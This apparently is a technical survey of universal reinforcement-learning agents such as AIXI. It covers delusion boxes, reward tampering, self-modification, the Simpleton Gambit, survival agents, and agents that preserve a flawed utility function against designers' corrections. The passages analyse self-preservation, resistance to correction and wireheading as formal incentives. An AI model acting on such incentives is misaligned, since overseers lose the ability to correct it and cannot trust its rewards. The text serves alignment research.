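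The model also assumes that the referee always reports the true utility exactly, so a single mistake would make the agent permanently rule out the true utility function. A different rule could allow for errors, but the agent couldn't learn the error rate by comparing rewards with true utilities, because it never sees the true utilities. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* raises this problem for any agent that learns the intended reward function directly. The designer has to specify how people's feedback depends on what they want, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Even if the specification is right, the agent could interrogate people by force to get better information.

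Reward alone is also poor evidence of the true utility. Everitt and Hutter (2018) argue in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that a learner that receives only rewards has essentially no chance of telling a good situation from a bad one with a corrupted signal, because it would receive the same reward in both. They recommend feedback about situations other than the present one. For example, a person could tell a cleaning robot in advance that switching off its cameras is bad, and the robot could check a suspiciously high reward against that information.

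The pool may also contain a utility function that values the sensor's reading itself. Everitt and Hutter (2016) warn that it could bring wireheading back, since an agent that believed in it would want a high reading for its own sake. While the sensor is accurate, this function agrees with the true one in every state, so rewards can't change their relative weights. If the sensor fails, a false reading can eliminate the true function but not the one that values readings. The designer therefore has to exclude such functions from the pool or give them very little initial weight.

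## How each agent treats changes to its own code

In the delusion box experiment, an agent could change its observations, but its own code was fixed. On a real computer, a program's code can be changed. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents that could change their own code in an environment that could read the code but not alter it. In the companion paper that introduced the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the code.

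### A program that the world can rewrite

Each action now has three parts, and each observation has two:

$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t, c'_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = \langle x_t, c_t \rangle.$$

As before, $d_t$ is a program for the delusion box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action. The new part, $c'_t$, is the program that the agent wants to run next. The inner environment receives this request and returns $c_t$, the program that will choose the next action, and $c_t$ may differ from $c'_t$. The rest of the observation, $x_t$, passes through the delusion box, but $c_t$ does not. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the program, so the environment can change the code but can't interrupt the computation.

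The agent's original program, $c_0$, takes the action with the highest value, where

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o = \langle x, c \rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\, w(t,|h'|)\, u(h') + v_t\big(h'\,c(h')\big) \,\big], \qquad h' = hao.$$

In the original template, the agent assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step. Here it predicts the action $c(h')$ that the returned program will take, even if it isn't the best one. It still scores the results with its current utility function.

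An agent in this setting is mortal in the sense that a change to its code could leave it unable to optimize its utility function. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) instead defines death as the missing probability of a semimeasure. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that an ordinary universal agent can foresee some kinds of harm. It can predict that a falling anvil will crush its sensors and motors, because these belong to the environment. But *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that AIXI treats its policy as impossible for any event in the environment to overwrite.

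### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring tested their agents with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. The Alignment Forum's *simpleton gambit* page describes it as a reward larger than the agent could get otherwise, on condition that the agent makes itself unable to do anything but some default action afterwards. The environment needs only to read the agent's code to make this offer. A utility maximizer that is sure the offer is genuine will accept it. If the agent is mistaken, it will earn very little and be unable to do anything about it.

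Suppose a reward agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step by working, the gambit gives 1 per step, and accepting a false offer leaves it with nothing. The agent should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine. With the same rewards and a plan of 100 steps, the threshold for trying a delusion box was only about 1%. The thresholds differ because the agent can go back to work if the box fails, but not after it has turned itself into a simpleton.

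A knowledge-seeking agent would not become a simpleton for reward, but it might for information. If it expected to learn less on its own, it would accept an offer to have an encyclopedia read aloud for as long as it remained a simpleton. Its utility depends only on the history, so the information counts even though the simpleton can't use it.

### The survival agent

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose only task is to keep its original code. Its utility is 1 when $c_t = c_0$ and 0 otherwise. The delusion box can't alter $c_t$, so this agent can't fake its own survival. That protection comes from the setup, not the objective. A real machine would have to check its code through some physical channel, which it might be able to tamper with.

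The survival agent benefits from exploring to the extent that it can learn about dangers safely, but in some environments it will stop exploring (Statement 5). In Ring and Orseau's example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 causes the environment to delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. The deletion works like a negative reward. A proof like Orseau's for AIXI shows that the agent eventually stops taking action 0 for good, so it won't find out if the environment later changes its response to that action.

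The agent has little reason to explore because action 1 already gives it the highest possible utility. If it plans 100 steps ahead, it will certainly lose one step's utility by trying action 0, so the experiment is worthwhile only if it expects the result to prevent more than one step of lost code later.

### How a reward agent comes to resemble it

For example, a reward agent might have to choose one of two rooms to work in for ten steps. The safe room gives a reward of 0.4 per step. The dangerous room gives 0.9, but there is a 10% chance that something will wipe the agent's program as it enters. Without a delusion box, the agent expects a total reward of 4 in the safe room and $0.9 \cdot 9 = 8.1$ in the dangerous one, so it takes the risk. With a working delusion box, an intact agent receives 1 per step in either room, so the expected totals are 10 and 9. The agent now chooses the safe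 room, because the dangerous one can't increase its fabricated reward and might wipe the program that fabricates it.

In Statement 6, Ring and Orseau state that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. "Optimal" again means that the agent already knows its environment. They assume that the agent's program is always either $c_0$ or a "simpleton", which takes the same ordinary action at every step, sets the box to output 0 and always outputs a request to remain a simpleton. They also assume that the informational part of the observation can hold everything the inner environment sends, so the agent can fabricate its reward and still receive that information.

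Both agents have the same horizon function, so Ring and Orseau need only show that their utilities agree:

$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0.$$

If the original program $c_0$ is running, it sets the box to output 1, because an optimal reward agent would not choose a lower reward. Otherwise, the simpleton has replaced $c_0$ and set the box to output 0. A reward of 1 therefore shows that $c_0$ was still in place.

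This conclusion depends largely on the assumption about the simpleton. If the replacement program instead set the box to 1 and did nothing else, the survival agent would still resist the change, but the reward agent would not object as long as the rewards continued. In the Simpleton Gambit, it would even volunteer. The two agents have the same interests only if every possible replacement would earn less than the original. This is plausible for accidental damage, which would probably leave a program unable to operate the box, but less plausible for a replacement that the agent designs itself.

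The other direction depends on a reliable box that the agent knows how to use. The agent must also be able to observe its environment while using the box to fabricate its reward, or it couldn't watch for threats as the survival agent does.

The match is also off by one step, because Ring and Orseau define the survival agent's utility by $c_t$ but use $c_{t-1}$ in the argument. A reward agent that counts ten rewards therefore corresponds to a survival agent that counts nine. More importantly, Ring and Orseau expect the learning versions of the two agents to become identical in the limit, but Statement 5 gives a reason to doubt this. An agent that stops exploring may never learn what the optimal agent knows.

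### Agents that have to blind themselves

The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to make its inputs perfectly predictable. Ring and Orseau again allow only one replacement program, the simpleton, which this time lets the inner environment's observations through unaltered. In a complicated world, unaltered observations would cause many prediction errors, so the agent has reason to protect its code.

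To protect itself, however, the agent needs information about the world, and looking at the world causes the errors it wants to avoid. Ring and Orseau call this its "cruel dilemma". If there are two possible observations, the agent loses at most half a correct prediction per look on average, because it always predicts the likelier one. Suppose a look has a 1% chance of revealing an avoidable threat that would make the agent lose 60 correct predictions. Looking then saves 0.6 correct predictions on average, which is more than the agent loses by looking, so it should look. If the threat would make it lose only 30, looking saves 0.3, and the agent may prefer not to look.

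The prediction-seeker also has less to lose than the reward agent, because it can make only a limited number of errors in a deterministic world. A reward agent that became a simpleton would lose its reward at every step.

The goal-seeking agent has a similar conflict, but its choice depends on its goal. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might find a safe place before using the box, or give up the box and pursue its goal in the inner environment. The box may be the better choice if pursuing the real goal is dangerous. The agent could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

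They conclude that all three agents that use the box become "mere survival agents", but this is too strong for the goal-seeker, which can achieve its goal only once. The robot that recognizes a finished wall from three pictures needs to survive only three steps of fabricated observations. After that, it gains nothing from keeping its code.

### Why a knowledge-seeker is not a survival agent

A knowledge-seeking agent must prevent damage to its code to keep choosing informative actions. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the agent "somewhat more timorous", but they claim in Statement 7 that it still can't be reduced to a survival agent.

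They argue this using a simpler agent that gets utility 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. Assume that a modified agent receives only a predictable 0. Any surprise then shows that the code is intact, but intact code doesn't guarantee a surprise. Survival is therefore necessary for this agent's utility but not sufficient. (Ring and Orseau attach the two arrows of the equivalence to the wrong halves of this argument.)

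The difference in utility can lead to different behavior here. In the earlier lever example, KL-KSA risked its sensors once it had no other way to learn, and it would take the same risk with its code. A survival agent would have no reason to touch the lever.

### Whether an agent would rewrite its objective

An agent that can edit its code could replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard considered this because it could undo his model-based design by replacing a utility function that gives the agent no reason to delude itself with one that does.

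He represents an agent by a self-modifying policy $\pi$, which maps each history to an action $a'$ and a policy $\pi'$ to use next. The values are

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent $\pi^*$ always chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. If several pairs tie and at least one of them keeps $\pi^*$, it chooses one of those. Hibbard asks why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement.

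By Proposition 4, $\pi^*$ will never replace itself. If it did, the tie-breaking rule would require some other policy $\pi'$ to be strictly better after the current action, so $\pi'$ would have to do better than $\pi^*$ after some observation. But both policies are evaluated with the same $u$ and $\gamma$, and at that point $\pi^*$ would choose the best available action and next policy, with options that include whatever $\pi'$ would choose. So $\pi'$ can't do better. The proof doesn't depend on the utility being model-based, so it also applies to an agent that seeks reward or knowledge.

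It does require that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. The Simpleton Gambit violates this condition because the environment rewards the agent for changing its code, so the change is an improvement by the agent's present utility function.

Proposition 4 also depends on the constant discount factor, so it doesn't cover Ring and Orseau's reward agent, even if the environment ignores that agent's code. This agent has a planning window that moves forward with it. Suppose the window covers two steps, and at step 2 the agent can either take a reward of 0.5 or wait and receive 1 at step 3. At step 2 it would wait. At step 1, however, it counts only the rewards at steps 1 and 2, so it can gain by rewriting its code to make sure it takes the 0.5.

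Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its predictions, although the proposition may also seem to imply that it never will. The agent can't judge a better model by looking forward with its existing one, but it learns the better model from its past, as the framework already allows.

### Three ways to judge a changed agent

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for cases in which it fails. In their model, with each action the agent also chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They distinguish three kinds of agent by how each evaluates this choice.

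A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all later actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what its changed policy will do. Ring and Orseau's equation for $v_t$ and Hibbard's equations both describe realistic agents.

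Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The change takes effect after the current move. Suppose playing well earns an average reward of 0.5 per step and playing carelessly would earn 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

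| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because every later situation will then seem perfect to it. Everitt and colleagues warn that it may afterwards care only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring its old utility function, although it might equally not care whether someone switches it off. The ignorant agent doesn't want to damage itself but may do so by accident, because it overlooks how the change will affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this way, which fits AIXI's assumption about its own policy.

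Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent assigns some probability to every possible percept, so a policy that would act badly after any of them lowers the value of the action that installs it, and the agent chooses a different action. A new policy might still act badly in situations that the agent will never reach. The result improves on Proposition 4 because it needs no tie-breaking rule. Hibbard showed that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even of ignorant agents, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, such as running the same calculations faster.

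"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. This should be read as a claim about guarantees, since an ignorant agent might never happen to harm itself. It also assumes that neither percepts nor utility respond to the modifications. A genuine Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption by rewarding the agent for giving up its intelligence, and a realistic agent would accept it.

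An agent that keeps its utility function can still wirehead. A realistic chess agent whose utility is its reward has no reason to change that function, but it could alter the chess program to send it a reward of 1.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that common learning methods don't meet the theorem's conditions. Model-free agents don't evaluate future scenarios with their current utility function. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of the best policy instead of the one the agent will follow, so they don't predict how a modification will affect later behavior.

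### The costs of keeping a goal

A realistic agent will preserve a bad utility function as carefully as a good one, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct mistakes in it. If learning about values would change its utility function, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. Dewey's formula for value learners avoids this incentive.

Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may remove an exploration routine from its code if exploring lowers its expected utility. If an agent such as Inq could rewrite itself to maximize expected reward alone, it might stop exploring too early, as AIXI does.

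A goal that permits corrections could have the opposite fault and give the agent a reason to change itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for this. The test caps the value of each state in which the agent's goal has changed at the value of the same state with the goal intact, measuring both by the original goal. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal encourages tampering. In the Simpleton Gambit, being a simpleton is worth 1 per step and staying intact is worth 0.5. The cap removes the advantage of accepting the gambit, so the reward goal fails the test.

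### Small errors in choosing actions

The theorem for realistic agents also requires perfect optimization. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choices may fall short of the best value by up to $\varepsilon$. Such an agent could install a program that works well until step $t$ and then wastes value. Seen from the first step, the waste counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ of its later size, so a large future loss can fit within a small present margin. They show that the worst possible loss, as valued at step $t$, is

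$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound starts at 0.01 and reaches 10, the most any agent could obtain, by step 67. Heavier discounting makes it rise faster. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do so badly.

Errors in what the agent knows or values don't grow this way. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step and it optimizes perfectly, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$, however long it runs. With a similar error in its beliefs, it loses at most about 1.65. The agent still chooses well by its own slightly mistaken standards and has no reason to install a worse successor.

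This result matters for universal agents because the versions of AIXI that a program can approximate in the limit are those that act within a fixed margin of the best value. If they could rewrite their code, the theorem for perfect optimizers would not rule out gradual decline.

### When the agent has no boundary

In all these models, the agent's code is still distinct from the rest of the world. In 2012, Orseau and Ring went further with a framework called space-time embedded intelligence, which starts from a block of memory in a realistic environment. The problem is to find the initial arrangement of bits in that block that would lead to the best future, according to some measure of utility. The environment computes everything that follows, so no external computer runs the agent.

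Wyeth and Hutter consider this framework general enough to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the difficulty arises because an artificial agent in the real world could copy itself or divide itself among many machines. Tětek and colleagues observe that it may not be possible to define self-modification without a clear boundary between agent and environment.

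## AIXI with an arbitrary utility function

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter defined a version of AIXI that accepts any continuous utility function on whole histories, finite or infinite. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture. However, some hypotheses in the mixture stop predicting partway through a history, which makes "expected utility" ambiguous, and for some utility functions no best policy exists.

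### Earlier proposals on a forum

LessWrong users had already tried to generalize AIXI's objective. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja replaced total reward with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that such a function still depends only on what the agent can perceive.

Mennen's utility function takes a program $q$ and the agent's actions, which together determine everything that happens. To make room for it, he moved the reward term inside AIXI's sum over programs and replaced it with $U$:

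$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})\, =\, o_{1:m}} U(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-|q|}.$$

Mennen writes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading. It has no reason to falsify its observations for their own sake, but the designer now has to write a function that can examine any program and recognize what is good in it. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth points out a further difficulty. A program that predicts the agent's percepts may compute only what the agent perceives, so it need not explicitly simulate every person the designer wants $U$ to find.

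### Where the probability goes missing

Wyeth and Hutter keep utility as a function of histories, so they have to deal with the mixture's missing probability. The semimeasure loss at a string $x$ is the probability that goes missing there:

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa),$$

where $a$ ranges over the symbols that could come next. In their earlier example, where "0" and "1" have value 1/4 each, the loss at the empty string is 1/2 and nothing more goes missing after the first symbol.

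Suppose a sequence has utility 10 if it starts with 0 and utility 2 if it starts with 1, and each case has probability 1/4, leaving half the probability unassigned. The assigned probability contributes $10/4 + 2/4 = 3$ to the expected utility. If we treat the missing half as the probability that the sequence ends, with utility 0, the expected utility is 3. If we normalize by dividing the missing half equally between the two cases, it is 6. If we assume the worst, the missing half goes to sequences that start with 1, and the expected utility is 4.

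Wyeth and Hutter show that there is exactly one ordinary probability measure on finite and infinite histories under which the interaction ends at each finite history $x$ with probability $L_\nu(x)$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* handles the missing probability similarly, by assigning it to an extra symbol outside the normal alphabet. Expected utility is then well defined once the designer gives every finite history a utility. Which utilities make sense depends on what the missing probability means.

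### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the loss as the agent's chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept can't act again, because its policy chooses actions only after percepts. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the missing probability led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent therefore implicitly assigns death a reward of 0.

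This equivalence applies to the recursive value, which counts every reward the agent receives before the environment ends. The iterative value, Hutter's older definition for infinite horizons, counts only histories that continue forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which action α yields a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β yields a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ followed by zeros forever. An agent using the iterative value chooses β because it ignores the reward from α. The paper also proves that near-optimal agents with an infinite horizon are limit-computable under the recursive value, but not in general under the iterative value.

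Death has an implicit reward of 0, so it is the worst possible outcome if the other rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death as long as another action has positive value. If we subtract a constant from all the other rewards so that they become negative, death becomes the best outcome, and the agent will choose certain, immediate death whenever it can. In an environment that never ends, the subtraction would not change the agent's choices, because every reward would fall by the same amount.

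Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safeguard, because an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a significant design problem.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can become too confident of surviving. Suppose the environment ends with probability 0.1 at every step, and the agent also considers a safe twin, which gives percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment against its twin by 0.9. Even if the dangerous environment starts out 1,000 times as probable, the twin is more probable after 66 steps. The agent has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving that long, but if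 it does, it will wrongly conclude that it is more likely to be in the safe environment.

Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero along the history it experiences. It may still expect to die if it acts differently. For example, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about whether the jump would kill it.

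Wyeth doubts that missing probability has much to do with death. As his post explains, the mixture tends to end after histories that are simple to describe, and many of these don't involve any threat to the agent. AIXI could also predict the destruction of its hardware without expecting the history to end. It might expect blank percepts from then on, or expect its actions to have no further effect. (Death by a change to the agent's code is different again, because the replacement program still receives percepts.)

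### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that stops printing may simply have failed to make further predictions. On this reading, the mixture is compatible with a set of probability measures, called a credal set, rather than specifying a single one. The measures in the set differ in how they distribute the probability missing at $x$ among the infinite continuations of $x$.

Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its expected utility under the least favourable measure in this set. This worst-case average is the Choquet integral, which gave the value of 4 in the example with utilities 10 and 2. For a bounded utility function $f$ with no negative values, it is

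$$\oint f\, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db = \min_{p \,\in\, \text{Core}(\nu)} \int f\, dp.$$

$\text{Core}(\nu)$ is the credal set, which consists of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. The middle expression integrates the probability that utility is at least $b$ over all thresholds $b$. In the example, every sequence has utility at least 2, so the probability is 1 for thresholds up to 2. Between 2 and 10, only sequences that start with 0 reach the threshold, and their probability is 1/4. The integral is therefore $2 \cdot 1 + 8 \cdot \tfrac14 = 4$.

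The usual reward value is a special case. If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation of any history gives zero reward forever, so its total is what the agent has already earned. The Choquet integral of discounted reward then equals the recursive value. Standard AIXI therefore makes the same choices whether we interpret the missing probability as death or as ignorance with a worst-case rule.

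The interpretations differ once rewards can be negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward also lowers the reward in the worst continuation, so it does not change which policy has the highest Choquet integral. An agent that maximizes this integral does not become suicidal merely because its rewards are negative.

Wyeth is not convinced that ignorance calls for pessimism. He sees no obvious philosophical reason for it, but he offers a technical one. For some utility functions, a short program can behave as expected until a simple history has occurred, then produce the worst possible continuation. The universal prior gives such programs substantial weight, so the worst case has a real effect even on an ordinary average. Wyeth notes that the same argument can work for the best case.

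He finds more justification for normalizing the universal prior, because the normalized version can learn to predict selected bits of a partly adversarial sequence and the unnormalized version fails to.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with an environment they call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

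Always taking action 1 is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1$. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ risks, so the recursive value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}.$$

An agent that maximizes the recursive value therefore prefers the safe policy.

Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy more than 2/3, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. The exact figure reverses the ranking. If the interaction ends at step $t$, which has probability $2^{-t}$, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. These rewards are worth $2^{-(t-1)}$ in total. Averaged over all the steps at which the interaction could end, they add

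$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-(t-1)} = \frac{2}{3},$$

so the risky policy is worth 4/3.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Only endless histories count (iterative value) | 1 | 0 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 |

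Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards makes the pessimistic agent choose safety, even if the environment never gives that reward. A designer who uses the Choquet integral must therefore choose the range of rewards carefully.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards shows the other difference. Under the death interpretation, the safe policy is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent switches to the risky policy. Under the worst-case rule, with only these two rewards possible, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −5/3, so the ranking doesn't change.

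### Why continuity guarantees a best policy

Suppose an agent can act once, at any step. Acting at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, and never acting gives 0. Without discounting, acting at step 10 is worth 0.9 and at step 100, 0.99. Waiting one more step before acting is always better, so no policy is optimal. Mennen gives the same example in his post and points out that an agent following his formula would wait forever and get nothing.

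Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. Histories that agree for long enough must then have nearly the same utility, whatever happens afterwards. Formally, for an infinite history $\omega$, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first $n$ steps must both approach $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows. The utility function in the waiting example is not continuous because, however long the agent has waited, it could still get 0 by never acting or almost 1 by acting much later. Discounting by a factor of 0.9 per step would make the function continuous. The utility of acting at step $t$ would then be $0.9^t(1 - 1/t)$, which is highest at step 4.

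The proof that an optimal policy exists relies on the sets of actions and percepts being finite. It starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. Infinitely many of them must choose the same first action. Among those, infinitely many must also respond in the same way to every possible first percept, and so on. Repeating this selection defines a limit policy that, for any number of steps, agrees with some policies in the sequence for that many steps. Continuity ensures that its value is the limit of theirs. This last step fails in the waiting example, where the policies "wait $n$ steps, then act" have values approaching 1, but their limit is "wait forever", which is worth 0.

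Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. A utility function that is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 otherwise is not continuous, yet pressing the button now is optimal. If a utility function has no optimal policy, Mennen suggests choosing a policy whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the supremum and following it forever. If the agent instead reconsidered at every step, it might keep postponing the action that earns the utility.

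### Values that a program can approximate from below

Some versions of the value are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can print a rising series of lower bounds that converges to the value, though nobody may know how close the latest bound is. Wyeth and Hutter show that the best achievable Choquet value under the universal mixture has this property if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and itself lower semicomputable.

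The Choquet integral needs only the mixture's values for sets of histories, which a program can approximate from below. Assigning utilities freely to finite histories also requires the probability of ending at each one. That probability is the difference between two values whose estimates both rise as the program runs, so the estimated difference can go up or down.

When 0 is the lowest reward, the value of discounted reward under the death interpretation equals the Choquet integral, so it is lower semicomputable. This generally fails when rewards can be negative. For example, reversing the sign of every reward also reverses the sign of the value, so approximations from below become approximations from above.

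The stronger property does not directly make near-optimal agents easier to approximate, because they need only a limit-computable value. Wyeth and Hutter say that it can help prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges.

### Which earlier agents the definition covers

Wyeth and Hutter write that their work "subsumes" the utility functions proposed by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau. We can check many cases at once by considering a discounted sum of utilities for individual steps,

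$$U(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma_k\, u(h_{1:k}), \qquad |u| \le B, \qquad \sum_k \gamma_k < \infty.$$

If two histories $h$ and $h'$ agree for the first $n$ steps, those steps contribute equally to both sums, so

$$|U(h) - U(h')| \le 2B \sum_{k>n} \gamma_k.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $n$ grows, so $U$ is continuous. The definition requires non-negative utilities, which we can ensure by adding the same constant to the utility of every history, finite or infinite.

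Discounted reward is a continuous utility function, so requiring continuity does not stop an agent from using a delusion box. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says he doesn't imagine that a safe but useful utility function is easy to write down. Ring and Orseau's reward agent is harder to describe with one utility function because its planning window moves forward at each step. Each decision maximizes a continuous function of the next few steps, but there may be no single function that all its decisions maximize.

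Square-KSA satisfies the condition if we discount its utilities, which lie between −1 and 0. Shannon-KSA needs a separate argument because its utilities are unbounded. Suppose there are 256 possible percepts, and the mixture gives weight $2^{-100}$ to an environment that chooses among them uniformly at random. Every history of $k$ steps then has probability at least $2^{-100} \cdot 256^{-k}$, so its surprises total at most $100 + 8k$ bits. Discounting by 0.9 per step shrinks the weights much faster than this bound grows, so the discounted sum is continuous. KL-KSA also satisfies the condition, because the divergence it gains from a percept never exceeds that percept's Shannon utility. Without discounting, total surprise is not continuous, because after any finite history the rest might be perfectly predictable or surprising forever.

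The result about approximation from below does not hold for all of these agents. Ring and Orseau's utility $-\rho(h)$ rises as $\rho(h)$ falls, so a program that approximates $\rho(h)$ from below approximates the utility from above.

Hibbard's model-based utility lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted sum is continuous. The most probable model $\lambda(h)$ can change abruptly as the history grows, but this does not break continuity because the utility of each step depends only on the history up to that step. Since $\lambda(h)$ is computable, the approximation result also applies if the software that matches specifications to the model always halts.

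Mennen's proposal is the exception, because his $U$ can give different utilities to two programs that print the same observations. We can convert $U$ into a utility function on histories by averaging it over the programs that could have produced each history, weighted by the prior. For a finite lifetime, this conversion preserves the expected utility of every policy, and the new utility function is automatically continuous.

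For an infinite lifetime, the converted function may not be continuous. Suppose the agent considers only programs that ignore its actions, and $U$ is 0 for programs that print zeros forever and 1 for programs that eventually print a 1. The history of endless zeros then has utility 0, but a history with a 1 after any number of zeros has utility 1. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem therefore does not cover this agent. Mennen's proof does, because it requires only that $U$ change continuously with the actions for each program. Every policy is optimal in this simple case, though, because the actions have no effect. The converted function also depends on the prior, so two agents with the same $U$ can assign different utilities to the same history if they weigh the programs differently.

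## Whether the objective or the prior decides the behaviour

Universal agents act on both their beliefs and their objectives, so a difference in behaviour can come from either. To separate the two, we use an invented example in which we first give several agents the same beliefs and different objectives, and then change the beliefs.

### Four agents in one world

Suppose an agent lives for ten steps in a world with five places. It spends each step at one place and can move freely between them. A lever gives a reward of 0.8 per step. A delusion box shows the agent whatever the agent has programmed it to show, including a reward of 1. A fair eight-sided die rolls once per step, and the agent knows the odds, so each roll has an entropy of 3 bits. A corridor has three closed doors, each leading to a red or green room, and opening a door takes one step. A lamp burns only while the agent tends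 it.

The agents know all this except the colours of the three rooms, so each starts with the same eight equally likely hypotheses. They plan perfectly and give all ten steps equal weight. The model-based agent's designer specified a utility of 1 for each step on which the lamp burns.

| Plan for the ten steps | Reward agent | Shannon-KSA | KL-KSA | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
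| Use the delusion box | 10 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Watch the die | 0 | 30 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Open the doors, then watch the die | 0 | 24 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Tend the lamp | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 10 |

The agents have different best plans. The reward agent uses the box because 1 is more than 0.8. Shannon-KSA stays at the die, since each door would give it 1 bit instead of 3. Square-KSA would also stay there, because its total would be −1.25 at the die and −2.375 if it opened the doors first. KL-KSA opens the doors because it has nothing to learn from a die whose odds it knows. The model-based agent could program the box to show a burning lamp, but the lamp in its model would still be out.

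KL-KSA needs only three of its ten steps, and any three work equally well. If its planning window moved forward at each step, it could postpone the doors forever, unless it gave slightly more weight to early discoveries.

The numbers in this example make the agents disagree as much as possible. If each room could have any of sixteen colours, a door would provide 4 bits, and Shannon-KSA would also start with the corridor (33 bits against 30). If the lever gave a reward of 1, the reward agent would have no reason to prefer the box. Changing the objective alone can therefore change behaviour, but it doesn't always.

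### The same objective with different beliefs

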